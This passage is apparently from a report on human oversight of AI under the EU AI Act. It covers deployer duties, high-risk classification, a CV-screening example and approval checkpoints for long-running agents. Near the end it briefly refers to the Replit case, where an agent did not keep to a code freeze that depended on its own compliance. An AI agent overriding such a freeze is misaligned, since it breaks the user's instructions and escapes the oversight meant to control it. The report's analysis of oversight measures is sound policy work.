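Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. The closest it comes is a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border authorities.

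Article 14 also sets no minimum share of harmful actions that reviewers must catch. Reviewers who understand automation bias may still miss most of them, and it isn't clear how many they could miss before a regulator judged the oversight ineffective. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for assuming that oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

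The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams tend to assume an organisation chart covers human oversight. A chart doesn't show whether the people named on it have the training or time to overrule a system.

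As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, the date is now 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

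A system already in use before its compliance date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most LLM products probably won't stay exempt for long, because the companies in Cleanlab's survey often rebuilt theirs. However, not every rebuild will count as a significant change.

### Which applications count as high-risk

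A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people from biometric data. It also says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. The high-risk purposes don't include refunds or ordinary programming, so the AI Act's oversight duties don't apply to the refund agent or most coding agents.

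A system with a listed purpose is still exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The European Commission's *Article 6* requires a provider that relies on an exemption to document its reasoning before release.

The Commission has drafted more detailed guidance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which was open for consultation until 23 July 2026. The final version may differ from the draft, which gives these examples from working life:

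| Application | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | The ranking influences who advances |
| Assigns shifts by workers' past performance | High-risk | It affects pay and access to work |
| Checks applicants' licences in official registers | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It has no influence on selection |
| Answers new employees' questions about company policy | Usually not high-risk | The hiring decision is already over |

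A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. According to Mondaq, human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose the farm-supply shop buys an LLM tool that reads 400 applications for a sales job and lists the best 20. The European Commission would class the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override its ranking, because the ranking is a main input to their decision. From December 2027, the provider of a newly released tool would have to help recruiters interpret the scores and let them overrule the tool or stop it. The shop would need a trained recruiter with the authority to disagree with it, and would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool.

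The recruiter could still do a poor job even if she never skips an approval. If she reviews only the 20 applicants on the list, however carefully, she never sees the 380 whom the tool left out, who are the most likely to have suffered from its mistakes. Suppose the tool wrongly rejected 19 of them. If she also reads 30 of the 380 applications, chosen at random, she has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 19, provided she recognises the mistake. At two minutes each, the extra reading takes an hour and costs $30 at the wage assumed earlier.

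Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't prescribe such a sample. A company that counted only its own losses might call it overkill, because a rejected applicant bears most of the harm. Those losses alone don't show that the sample is overkill, since the Act also covers risks to applicants' rights.

The provider could instead sell a simpler tool that extracts information from CVs and puts it in a database for recruiters to search. The draft exempts such a tool, although it names one exemption and cites the letter for another, which the final version will presumably correct. The provider and the shop could decide for themselves how much to check. If the provider later added a score for each applicant, the exemption would no longer apply.

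### An internal document search

Suppose the shop's employees use a chatbot to look up warranty terms in company documents. The IAPP distinguishes a chatbot that answers employees' general questions from a system that ranks applicants or assesses creditworthiness, but adds that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, so the shop should still write down what the tool is for. If it only finds and summarises documents, Articles 14 and 26 don't apply, and approving each answer would probably be overkill because employees can open the original document.

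The tool's classification could change even if the model stayed the same. If managers used records of the questions to judge which employees were struggling, the tool could fall under the rules for systems that evaluate or monitor workers.

A tool outside the high-risk class can also do serious harm. For example, a misconfigured Copilot described in the study by Thurner and colleagues exposed employees' salaries. As in the Replit case, the missing control was a limit on access.

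### Approval for long-running agents

Article 14 doesn't specify how a person should oversee an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, addresses this in a companion report on agents. The report accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to risk, live monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems.

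The report cites Singapore's own framework for agents, which lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. In the shop, these could be a $20,000 tractor refund, a payment the bank can't recall, the fortieth refund to one address, and anything else the manager wants to see.

The report doesn't specify how reliable an agent must be before a team relaxes approval, and the answer depends on the stakes. By the earlier calculation, the shop needs 96,000 harmless refunds in a row before it stops reviewing refunds that could lose $20,000 each, but only 96 before it stops reviewing $20 refunds for lost parcels.

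The report also recommends that developers build the means to stop or override an agent into the system, outside the agent's own reasoning. A code freeze that works only if the agent follows it, as in the Replit case, doesn't meet that standard.

The guidance is voluntary, and its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell or develop agents and benefit if customers accept fewer interruptions. But academic experiments on warnings also found that people pay less attention as requests accumulate, so the evidence against requiring approval for every action doesn't come only from these companies.

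### Whether incidents and laws change what teams build

No known study shows that incidents or legal duties lead teams to add oversight. Replit changed its product within days of Lemkin's posts, and Masad presented the changes as a response to them, which is good evidence about one company. Sinch's figures on rollbacks show that companies react when agents cause trouble, but they don't show which controls those companies build afterwards.

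The evidence that legal duties lead teams to add oversight is weaker still. In Cleanlab's survey, regulated firms planned to add approval features more often than unregulated ones, but regulation may not be the reason. A bank, for example, has more to lose from a wrong payment than most firms do. The Singapore Consensus calls for stronger incentives and accountability because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. That is a reason to expect legal duties to help, though nobody has yet measured their effect.

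The EU's postponement gives researchers time to test whether legal duties lead teams to add oversight. They could record what human oversight there is now for tools that rank job applicants and for exempt tools, such as interview schedulers, then check both groups again after 2 December 2027. If override features and staff training spread among the ranking tools but not the exempt ones, the law would be the most likely cause.

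Providers could make the comparison unreliable by releasing ranking tools early to qualify for the exemption for existing systems, or by dropping the ranking feature. Researchers would also have to watch recruiters at work, since a provider can add an override button that recruiters never use.
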